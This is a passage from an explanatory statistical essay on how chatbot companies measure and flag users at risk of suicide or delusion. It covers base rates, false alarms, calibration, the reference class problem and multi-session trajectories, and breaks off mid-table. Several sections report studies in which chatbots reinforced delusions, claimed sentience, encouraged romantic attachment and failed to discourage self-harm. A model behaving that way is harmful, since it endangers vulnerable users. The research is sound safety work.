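| 10% | 100,000 | 7,576 | 93% |
| 1% (Ash sample) | 10,000 | 8,333 | 55% |
| 0.15% (suicidal planning, ChatGPT users) | 1,500 | 8,405 | 15% |
| 0.07% (psychosis or mania, ChatGPT users) | 700 | 8,412 | 8% |
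| 0.01% | 100 | 8,417 | 1% |

As the base rate falls below 1%, the number of false flags barely changes, because nearly everyone is a non-case, while the number of true flags shrinks with the base rate. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. With 800 million users and a base rate of 0.15%, the detector would correctly flag 1.2 million people and wrongly flag 6.7 million.

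This calculation treats a rate per conversation as a rate per user. The Ash researchers measured how often the judge errs on one conversation, while OpenAI counted people over a week. Someone who has ten conversations in a week gives the judge ten chances to raise a false flag, so the true number of false flags could be higher. A later section covers how several flags on one user combine.

Other differences could raise or lower the share of flags that are right. The Ash clinicians counted any current suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so users with suicidal thoughts but no plan would add to the false flags. But a request for a recipe or code is easier to clear than a conversation about despair, so the judge might make fewer mistakes on ChatGPT's traffic. The Ash judge doesn't screen for psychosis, and that row assumes a detector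 that is equally good at finding it. Even for the same condition, at a base rate of 0.15%, the specificity interval of 98.1% to 99.7% means that anywhere from 7% to 33% of flags would be right.

OpenAI's own system probably raises fewer false flags than the Ash judge, which would flag almost 1% of users. If OpenAI's system flagged 0.15% of users, it wrongly flagged at most 0.15%, so its specificity must be at least 99.85%. The post does not give the share of flagged users who were at risk, which could still be high or low.

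The company says in a footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". At a base rate of 0.15%, a detector that caught every case could wrongly flag only about one non-case in 6,000 for nine in ten of its flags to be right. By the rule of three, showing that a detector is that good would take about 18,000 human-labelled non-cases with no false flags.

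An assessor who needs only the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) can estimate it with less work by having people check a random sample of flags from the traffic in question. If they checked 200 flags and confirmed 30, the estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 21%.

### Measuring a population rate with unreliable flags

A detector whose flags are 85% wrong can still be useful for measuring a population rate. The correction from the first section, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, needs only the number of false flags and not their identity. In a million conversations with a true rate of 0.15%, the detector raises 9,905 flags, a flagged share of 0.9905%. Someone who knows that it catches every case and wrongly flags 0.8418% of non-cases can calculate

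$$\theta=\frac{0.009905-0.008418}{1-0.008418}\approx 0.0015$$

which recovers the 0.15%.

The method works even better for changes. Suppose the true rate doubles to 0.30% the following month. The flagged share rises from 0.99% to 1.14%, while chance would usually move it by no more than about 0.03 percentage points between two samples of this size. If the error rates stay the same, the change in the true rate is

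$$\theta_2-\theta_1=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Because the false flags largely cancel out in the subtraction, a developer can tell from about 11,400 flags that the problem has doubled, even though roughly 8,400 of those flags are wrong.

The level itself is harder to estimate. If the developer overestimates the specificity by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected rate comes out at 0.25%, and if they underestimate it by the same amount, at 0.05%. Over the full interval from the Ash sample, the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to 0.69%. Estimating the specificity to within 0.05 points would take about 130,000 human-labelled non-cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a group of reports where the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher than in the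 whole collection.

For more common conditions, the correction gives a usable answer. The Ash judge flagged 2.24% of the December conversations, which the correction lowers to 1.4%. Uncertainty in specificity alone gives a range of about 0.4% to 1.9%. The clinicians' direct count of 6 in 600 gives 1.0%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.2%. The 10,000 machine labels add little precision here because the error rates needed to correct them come from the same 600 conversations.

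Pinterest publishes its uncorrected rate internally until the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or until its overall bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. By the first rule, the severe reality distortion rate of 0.076% in Anthropic's disempowerment study would need correcting unless the classifier wrongly flagged fewer than about one conversation in 13,000. Pinterest also keeps measurement separate from enforcement. Dobi and colleagues explain that the labels behind its rates trigger no action against any content or user.

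No correction works for a detector that hardly responds to the condition. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. On one dataset it flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. The error rates and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit, according to the study. Its figure of one in five counts patterns of defects, while the flagged share counts turns of a conversation, so the corrected rates are presented only as rough illustrations. The same mismatch affects the calculation above for ChatGPT users.

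### Why scores on hard test sets do not carry over

Random traffic contains few cases of a rare condition, so developers often build test sets with many more, which raises the base rate. If half the conversations in a test set involved a suicidal user, 99% of the Ash judge's flags would be right. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, only 15% would be right.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and language models playing users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Clinicians rated the chatbots on five aspects of safety, such as whether they guided the user to human care, and 24% of the ratings were "high potential for harm". The judge models identified between 77% and 85% of these. One of them, GPT-4o, also gave this rating in about 6% of comparisons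 where a clinician had chosen a milder one.

A judge with a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 6% would be right in about four out of five of its "high potential for harm" ratings in a set like this one. If only 1% of replies in ordinary traffic deserved that rating, the judge would be right in about one out of eight.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because they depend on which cases and non-cases are in the test set. A set full of explicit statements about suicide makes a detector look more sensitive than it would be with people who hint. The judge in Bentley's study agreed with clinicians more closely when the simulated user was at imminent risk or disclosed a lot, although the subgroups were small. A set full of dark jokes and song lyrics makes a detector look less specific than it would be on requests for recipes. If a developer collects test cases only from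 conversations the detector has already flagged, the set will contain none of the cases it missed.

Scores for a chatbot's own replies have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". The company also estimated how much its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies in real traffic, so we can compare the test results with that estimate.

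| Area | Acceptable replies on the test set, before and after | Fall in undesired replies on the test set | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% and 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% and 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The test overstated the improvement in two areas and came close in the third. Selection probably explains part of the difference. If a model's failures are partly random, even an unchanged model will do better when retested on cases chosen because it failed them. The 27% also does not mean that the earlier model mishandled nearly three-quarters of real conversations about psychosis or mania.

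A developer can still sample likely violations more heavily and get an unbiased rate by recording each conversation's chance of entering the sample and weighting it by the inverse of that chance. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations have a high risk score. A team labels 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000, and finds 100 violations in the first group and one in the second. Violations make up about 5% of the labeled conversations. But each labeled conversation in the first group represents 10 conversations and each in the second represents 990, so the estimated total is 100 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,990 violations, or about 0.2% of the million.

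Pinterest samples in a similar way, which makes violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples as they would be if it sampled by number of views alone. In the worked example, a single conversation accounts for half of the estimate. Finding none in the second group would have given 0.1%, and finding two would have given 0.3%. Pinterest's system looks for such influential items, and when a rate jumps unexpectedly, experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change.

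### When the human labels disagree

All these calculations assume the human label is correct. In OpenAI's review, psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable. They were judging the replies, so the figure does not measure how often clinicians agree on whether a user is suicidal or psychotic.

Suppose that every reply has a correct label and each clinician independently finds it with probability $a$. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

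$$\text{agreement}=a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time, so a single label is wrong in roughly one case in seven. A majority vote of three would be right about 92% to 95% of the time. If the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on wrong labels, and their true accuracy will be lower than these figures. Some replies may have no correct label, because competent clinicians have different views of good care.

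In Bentley's study, three clinicians rated each conversation, and they split on about a quarter of the ratings. In the most common disagreement between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. A family that showed such a conversation to two clinicians could hear from one that the chatbot had behaved well and from the other that it had been dangerous.

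Agreement was much higher in the Ash audit, where two psychologists gave the same answer on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%. They mainly judged whether a user had expressed suicidal thoughts or mentioned self-harm, which is easier to settle than whether a reply was good. Even so, the random sample had only 11 flags, so if the clinicians had misjudged one of the five they labeled false, the positive predictive value would be 64% instead of 55%.

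When a condition is rare, a human reader's false positives can outnumber the real cases, just as a judge model's can. Suppose a clinician reads 10,000 conversations, 15 of which show suicidal planning, and wrongly sees it in 1% of the rest. The clinician will report about 100 false cases along with the 15 real ones. If a second clinician reads only the conversations the first one flagged, and makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, about one false case will remain. In practice the mistakes will often be related, since both clinicians may well misread the same ambiguous message.

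## Reading a score as one person's probability of harm

Some systems give each user a score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Suppose a chatbot company's system estimates a 15% chance that a user named Elena is having suicidal thoughts. Elena either has such thoughts or doesn't, so it isn't obvious what the 15% describes. The usual interpretation is that it describes other people who got the same score.

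### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among people who receive it, the share of cases equals the score. Let $s$ be a user's score, and let $Y$ be 1 if the user has suicidal thoughts and 0 otherwise. Then a calibrated system satisfies

$$P(Y=1\mid s=0.15)=0.15$$

and the same for every other score. To check this, clinicians could interview 1,000 users with scores near 15% and see whether about 150 of them have suicidal thoughts. (The positive predictive value does the same job for a yes-or-no flag.) Nobody can run the check on Elena alone, because 15% is compatible with either answer.

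A calibrated score can also be useless. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain for every day in a place where it rains on half of all days. These forecasts are calibrated, but so are those of a rival with a crystal ball who always correctly announces 0% or 100%. Dawid separates the two by checking calibration within subsets of days. If it rains only on odd-numbered days, the first forecaster's 50% is too low for that subset. In the strictest version, the tester may pick the subset using anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. A chatbot company can test its scores in the same way among teenagers, night-time users or any other group its system can identify.

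### Which group Elena belongs to

A reference class is the group whose frequency we use as the probability for one of its members, and everyone belongs to many such groups. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. If John Smith is English and has consumption, he has a 90% probability of harm judged by the first group and a 90% probability of benefit judged by the second, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

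Elena writes crime novels and has been asking the chatbot about a character's suicide. Her mother died last month. Suppose that the company has a million users and knows how many in each group have suicidal thoughts:

| Class | Users | Users with suicidal thoughts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Users who write fiction about suicide | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Recently bereaved users | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |

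All three rates are correct, and Elena belongs to all three classes. The obvious remedy is to use the rate for users who are both bereaved and writing fiction about suicide, but the table doesn't give it. If there are 200 such users, anywhere from none to all of them could have suicidal thoughts, so someone has to count those who do. If 30 do, the rate is 15%, which is higher than any rate in the table and is where Elena's score came from.

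The company could also take publication into account. Suppose that 100 of the 200, including Elena, are published authors, and that five of them have suicidal thoughts, compared with 25 of the other 100. A system that uses publication status would give Elena 5%, and one that doesn't would give her 15%. Both systems are calibrated. Dawid shows that the more detailed scores must average out to the cruder one, as 5% and 25% do here, but that doesn't make the cruder one wrong for someone who lacks the extra information.

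Each added detail makes the class more like Elena and leaves fewer people in it. With 30 cases among 200 users, the rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. If only four users also match her age and working hours, and one of them has suicidal thoughts, the rate is 25%, with an interval of 5% to 70%. Eventually the class contains only Elena. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate settles on a true value before then, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching people run out.

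Dawid also tries starting from individual forecasts instead of groups, and proves that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every calibration test based on it, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run. This comes close to giving each person a correct number, but either forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass, so even perfect calibration does not determine Elena's own number.

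Redefining the number as a degree of belief doesn't help either. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not just the frequency-based one. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) applies this to judgements about individuals and concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which objective facts should constrain our beliefs. A moderator who says "I'm 15% sure" still has to explain why the estimate should take account of bereavement but not publication.

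### The dispute over violence risk

Forensic psychologists have argued about this problem for years because courts use scores to help decide whom to confine. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of 618 offenders in one dataset, 192 were violent again after release. The share rose steadily from none of the 11 people in the lowest category to all nine in the highest. In the fifth category it was 41 out of 116, or 35%.

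In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such figures are too imprecise to use on individuals. For the fifth category, their 95% confidence interval was 27% to 44% for the group but 3% to 91% for a single offender. They called the individual-level results "virtually meaningless".

Both intervals came from a standard formula for a proportion, published by the statistician E. B. Wilson in 1927:

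$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of people observed, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat\theta=0.35$ and $n=116$, the formula gives the group interval. For the individual interval, Hart and his co-authors kept $\hat\theta$ at 0.35 and set $n$ to 1.

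In *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, Mossman and Sellke (2007) replied that this substitution makes no sense, since the 35% came from 116 people. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) point out that a sample of one person could show a rate of 35% only if about a third of that person reoffended. They also explain why a better formula would not solve the problem.

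If 60% of a group will be violent again, every member might have a 60% risk, or 60% of them might be certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. Under either assumption, if we pick two members at random, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the chance that exactly one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16. The two assumptions also give matching probabilities for samples of any other size, so we can't tell from data with one outcome per person how much individual risks vary within the group. Without further assumptions, there is therefore no interval for an individual's risk, whereas Hart and his co-authors thought there was a wide one.

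Repeated outcomes from the same people would settle the question, as they would for users' bad days. Imrey and Dawid note that researchers can collect them for migraines and epileptic seizures, but not for death. They suggest calling a rate "individualized" if it comes from people who share someone's measured characteristics, as Elena's 15% does, and reserving "individual" for a risk that belongs to that person alone.

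Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, criticizes an example used by Hart and his co-authors. A player draws one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. Their method gives a 75% chance of winning, with an interval of 12% to 99%. But the contents of the deck are known, so the chance is exactly 75%. That figure already accounts for the player's uncertainty about a single draw, and a ticket that pays a dollar for a win is still worth 75 cents.

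The critics are right about the statistics, and their point affects how a company should report Elena's score. The interval of 11% to 21% is the uncertainty in the rate among bereaved users who write fiction about suicide, not a range that probably contains Elena's own risk.

None of this shows that the instruments are good. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, consider group-based instruments useful for assessing an individual's risk, but find little evidence that any validated instrument predicts violence better than another. Mossman accepts that the same score can correspond to different rates of offending in different places. He also thinks there are many good reasons not to quote a score as an individual's risk, though the width of the interval isn't one of them.

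### General findings and particular people in court

Courts have to make this step from groups to individuals whenever a scientist testifies. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) write in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* that "scientists generalize while courts particularize." They distinguish framework evidence (general research findings) from diagnostic evidence, which applies those findings to the case at hand, and they want judges to use different standards for admitting each. An expert may know the research thoroughly and still have no reliable way of telling whether one person fits the findings.

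Framework evidence is sometimes enough. The *G2i Knowledge Brief* (MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, 2017) discusses research showing that the brain doesn't fully mature until the early twenties. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. Because that rule covers a whole class of people, nobody had to examine any individual defendant's brain. An expert who claimed that immaturity explained one defendant's crime would need evidence about that defendant.

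Someone who sues a chatbot company faces the same two steps that *Differential Etiology* describes for lawsuits over toxic substances. The plaintiff must show that the exposure can cause the injury in people generally, and then that the exposure, rather than something else, more likely than not caused the plaintiff's own injury.

A strong general result can fall well short of the second requirement. Suppose a flawless study finds that 15 in 10,000 heavy users develop a delusion, compared with 10 in 10,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. If chatbot use never prevents a delusion, and never just speeds up one that would have developed anyway, it caused five of the 15 cases. If we know only that a plaintiff is one of the 15, the probability that the chatbot caused their delusion is one third. That probability could rise far above one half if transcripts show the delusion first appearing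 in the conversations and growing with each reply, and it would fall if medical records show the same delusion years earlier.

### What suicide research found

The offenders' risks in the violence data were spread widely, from near zero to near certainty. Researchers who try to predict suicide have had much weaker predictors. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well some characteristic predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In a summary of the work, Franklin and Ribeiro report that hundreds of characteristics predict these outcomes, but only slightly better than random guessing.

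Even the best-known warning signs of suicide, such as depression and hopelessness, predict it only weakly. *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death* pooled studies published from 1971 to 2014 and found average odds ratios of 1.96 for suicidal thoughts, 1.63 for attempts and 1.33 for deaths. Correcting for publication bias lowered these estimates. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome are higher in people with the warning sign. If 15 in 100,000 people without a warning sign die by suicide in a year, an odds ratio of 1.33 means that about 20 in 100,000 people with it do.

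Models that combine many predictors are much better at ranking people, but suicide is so rare that most of the people they rank highest will not die by suicide. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 such models in 2019. Most ranked people well, but for most of the models that predicted death, no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide. Machine learning on health records has not solved the problem. In 2025 Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of it and found that the algorithms had given a low-risk rating to more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

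A tool can rank people well and still be a poor basis for deciding who gets care. In a hypothetical clinic with 100,000 patients, 50 will die by suicide within a year. The tool labels 5,000 patients high risk, and 20 of the deaths occur among them.

| Label | Patients | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Low risk | 95,000 | 30 | 0.03% |

Patients labeled high-risk are about 13 times as likely to die within the year as the others, but 99.6% of the high-risk patients will survive. If the clinic treated only that group, it would turn away 30 of the 50 people who will die.

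In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England, told staff who care for people after self-harm not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It told them to assess what each person needs and how to keep that person safe. This objection is sounder than the one about margins of error. Even if the clinic's 0.4% is perfectly calibrated, it is too small to determine who should receive care, and too many deaths occur in the other group.

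A chatbot company may still be able to detect suicidal users despite these results, because noticing that someone is talking about suicide now is much easier than predicting who will die next year. But the results do show why a score needs a stated outcome and period. If the company calibrated Elena's 15% against clinicians' findings of current suicidal thoughts, it estimates the chance that a clinician would find she has such thoughts now. Her chance of attempting suicide could be far lower.

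### Users whom the averages fail

The people most at risk from chatbots may be those whom the averages describe least accurately. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" A chatbot will typically suggest calling the police or going into hiding, which is sensible advice for most people who would write this, but it could strengthen a delusion in someone with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia.

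Suppose 1,000 people receive that reply, and it harms only the 50 who are delusional. A system that gives each reply a 5% risk of harm is calibrated, but 5% is far too low for the 50 and too high for everyone else. Human raters may not notice anything wrong, because they read the reply as most people would. Labelling more conversations won't help if the labels never record who was delusional.

A better reference class would help, but the information needed to define it may be missing. Garcia and colleagues observe that a chatbot can't tell from the message alone whether a cartel is really after the user. A psychiatrist would also consider the person's history, state of mind and manner of speaking. Treating everyone who reports a threat as delusional would shift the harm to people who are in danger. Privacy protections can also hide the rarest kinds of user, as when Anthropic's Clio removes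 small groups.

Following people over time can reveal classes that nobody had defined in advance. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* tracked 51 psychiatric inpatients for eight weeks and found that the average trend described individual patients poorly. It then fitted a separate trend to each patient and grouped patients with similar trends. The groups differed in well-being at the end of treatment. With so few patients, the study demonstrates a method more than it supports a conclusion about psychiatry, but a company with linked records and its users' consent could try the same method.

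### When the best available class is good enough

Defenders of risk scores reply that somebody has to decide what to do, and without a score they will fall back on intuition. According to Imrey and Dawid, half a century of research in many areas of health and behaviour shows that statistical predictions have usually matched or beaten expert judgement. Mossman gives the example of a 50-year-old man who learns that half of the people with his diagnosis die within five years. He doesn't know which half he is in, but he would be unwise to ignore the figure when deciding whether to buy an annuity that starts paying at 65.

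This answer is convincing for someone who makes the same decision many times. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making predictions about many people at once eases the reference class problem, and that statistical tools can then keep it small, although they can't solve it for any one person. A company that shows a helpline number to thousands of users with scores like Elena's can count how many needed it and adjust the threshold. Elena's family has only her case, so they can't use later cases to correct a mistake about her.

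Reading a score as one person's probability of harm also depends on the decision-maker knowing nothing relevant beyond the score. Mossman and Sellke ask what "individual risk" could mean if membership of a risk group is all we know about a person. But a moderator who opens Elena's conversation knows more. Elena may mention her editor's deadline, or she may have stopped writing about her character and started writing about herself. Imrey and Dawid would not expect an assessor to disregard a physical incapacity just because the instrument doesn't cover it. Mossman reasonably adds that people who adjust a score should have to show that their adjustments improve on it, since experts' confidence in their own judgement is often misplaced.

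Finally, comparing the score with intuition makes sense only if intuition is the real alternative. It may be in a bail hearing, but a chatbot can ask a user directly about suicidal thoughts, and a trained person can talk to her. If the company can arrange that conversation in time, it no longer has to choose between a score and a guess, and the score's role is to help decide whom to contact first.

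Dawid's compromise is to base scores on a few characteristics chosen in advance. The scores will be less specific to each person than they could be, but each class will have enough people to check calibration, and anyone who thinks their score omits something important about them can object. To do that, they need the company to disclose the class. For example, if Elena learns that her 15% risk score means that 30 of 200 recently bereaved users who wrote fiction about suicide had suicidal thoughts when clinicians interviewed them, she can point out that she has been writing crime novels for 20 years.

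## Judging a user from many conversations

A chatbot company usually holds many of Elena's conversations, and together they could reveal things that no single one does, including some harms that exist only across a long history. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and emotional attachments gradually change in worrying ways. A judge model that labelled one reply at a time would correctly flag none of them, so it would miss these changes.

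### The case for assessing trajectories

Dependence is about how often someone returns and what they give up to do so. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is kind to say once, but it means something else to a person who reads it at three in the morning for the fortieth night in a row. Delusions can similarly grow when each reply accepts slightly more of a belief than the last. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, call this implicit harm, because repeated emotional reinforcement can escalate distress without any language a toxicity filter would catch.

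In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) wants evaluators to follow the whole trajectory and report when risk first appears, how it builds, and whether the chatbot keeps trying to intervene. Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Medical schools already assess trainee doctors better, by having examiners watch a whole interview with an actor. Longer tests can also reveal failures that short ones miss. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more consistent.

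A long conversation doesn't help a judge that sees only one reply at a time. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) generated 157,054 turns of conversation in which simulated users moved through the stages of a crisis. But they withheld the conversation history from the judge so that it would assess each turn independently. The judge therefore couldn't tell whether a reassuring reply was the first or the twentieth.

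Scores that keep the order of turns can distinguish very different conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted simulated conversations into four types: low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tracked a score for delusion-related language over 34 turns. The score rose for simulated users modelled on people who posted often in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and stayed flat or fell for those modelled on people from forums on topics such as cooking and engineering. The researchers trained the score on posts from the same forums, so a rise may partly mean that the simulated user was sounding more like the people it was modelled on. In both studies a language model played the user, so neither shows what happens to a real person.

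### Chat logs from people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the real chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message and used a judge model to apply them. The model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

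One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Someone who read only the early conversations would have seen a person writing fiction. Elena's novels are a good explanation for her flags now, but that explanation may not hold next year.

The logs aren't enough to work out how to recognize the next such user, because everyone in the study had been harmed. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Seeing this in a new user would be strong evidence of harm if 5% of unharmed heavy users do it too, since it would then be 20 times as common among the harmed, but weak evidence if half of them do, since it would be only twice as common. The researchers also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion under their codes, so a detector built from those codes would catch nearly all of the 19 because of how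 they were selected. Moore and colleagues say the codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot classify a log as delusional.

A second study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used the logs to test other models. The researchers took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' conversations and had each model answer the user's messages. The history always continued with the original chatbot's reply, so a model's answers never changed what came next. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages also raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the analysis adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

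The same message can therefore get a worse reply at the end of a long history than in a new chat. Replaying a history doesn't reproduce what the user saw. Of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, 86.2% were delusional. When the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same histories, 50.3% of its replies were delusional. Some drop was likely because they had picked these conversations for their harmful replies. The replay also lacked any memory or hidden instructions that the original product used. Someone investigating how a chatbot treated a particular person needs the original transcript.

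### Microsoft's detectors

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft label single replies and leave the trajectory for later analysis. Their detectors look for eight AI behaviours. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a physical body or human experience. The other four are encouraging attachment by appealing to the AI's own needs, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement, and helping the user violate someone's privacy.

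The researchers prompted three language models in ways likely to provoke these behaviours and had a judge model label 47,062 replies. One person labelled a selection from 644 of them. The most accurate detector was a cascade, in which a simple classifier picks out suspicious replies and a judge model has to confirm each one. On human-labelled replies set aside for testing, its precision was 0.86 and its recall was 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours. The researchers then ran the cascade on conversations with real users.

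| Conversations | Replies | Cascade flags at least one behaviour | Judge alone does | Cascade flags that a person confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DelusionEval | 6,237 | 14.9% | 21.5% | 96.6%, in a small related set |
| WildChat | 10,066 | 1.5% | 0.4% | Not reported |
| Excerpts from the companion app Replika | 7,637 | Varies by behaviour | Varies by behaviour | 76.3%, with wide intervals |

The tenfold difference between the first two rows may not show that the measure can spot users in trouble, because DelusionEval selected its conversations for harmful replies and the two collections mostly come from different models. The WildChat figure is puzzling because the cascade flagged nearly four times as many replies as the judge alone, even though it flags only what the judge confirms and so should flag no more. Small variations in the judge's answers seem unlikely to explain the gap.

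Role-play may have inflated the number of flags on the Replika excerpts. The judge alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Actions between asterisks, a common way to write stage directions, appeared in 77.1% of the flagged replies and 25.1% of the unflagged ones. A user who knowingly role-plays a scene in which the chatbot pours tea could collect dozens of these flags. The researchers had excluded role-play from the training data, and they could not tell whether the flagged replies were real claims or fiction.

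Flags also came in runs. In DelusionEval, a behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as its average rate in the reply just after one that contained it. This may look like escalation, but part or all of it could come from differences between conversations. Let $q$ be the rate of a behaviour in one conversation, and suppose that replies within a conversation are independent. The chance of a second flag straight after a first, divided by the average rate, is then

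$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]^2}=1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{E[q]^2}$$

If a behaviour occurs in half the replies of one conversation in ten and never in the rest, its average rate is 5%. After one flagged reply, the chance that the next is flagged is 50%, ten times the average, even though no reply has made the next more likely to be flagged. To find out whether one flagged reply leads to another, an analyst has to subtract each conversation's own rate from its flags, as in the earlier study of users who disputed chatbot answers.

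Akpinar and colleagues warn against using their flags to judge specific users or conversations. The detectors analyze only the AI's side of a conversation, and nobody has yet tested which patterns of flags precede harm. The detectors are still useful for their intended purpose, showing a developer how its model behaves over time.

### How false alarms add up

A company could still combine the flags on one user's conversations, and it is worth seeing how far that gets. The judge model in the Ash audit wrongly flagged 0.84% of conversations without suicidal content. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one flag in $n$ sessions (separate conversations) is

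$$1-(1-0.0084)^n$$

The chance that a user is flagged at least once is 8% over ten sessions and 57% over a hundred. A rule that acts on any single flag will eventually catch most people who use a chatbot often.

Requiring more flags appears to solve the problem if mistakes are independent. In that case, a harmless user has a 0.3% chance of getting two or more flags in ten sessions and about a one in 100 million chance of getting five or more, so five flags would be close to proof that a user isn't harmless.

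But mistakes on the same person are rarely independent. Suppose that 1% of harmless users are novelists like Elena, whose research sets off the detector in half of their sessions. If the average false-alarm rate is still 0.84%, the rate for everyone else must be about 0.34%. Because the false alarms are concentrated on fewer people, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one flag in ten sessions falls from 8% to about 4%, while the chance of five or more rises from one in 100 million to one in 160.

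Validation on single conversations can't distinguish these two situations, because the error rate on a randomly chosen conversation is the same in both. Collecting more sessions doesn't help either, because it only measures more accurately how often Elena sets off the detector. If 1% of users are suicidal and talk about it in half of their sessions, they will produce the same counts as the novelists, and no threshold will separate the two groups.

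### Comparing four rules

The table applies four rules to hypothetical users with ten sessions each, where F marks a flag. The third rule flags a user whose last five sessions contain at least two more flags than the first five. The last column gives the probability, after the tenth session, that the user is currently suicidal.

| User | Sessions | Any flag | Five or more flags | Rise from own baseline | Hidden-state model |
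|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one false alarm | – – – F – – – – – – | Flagged | Clear | Clear | 0.2% |
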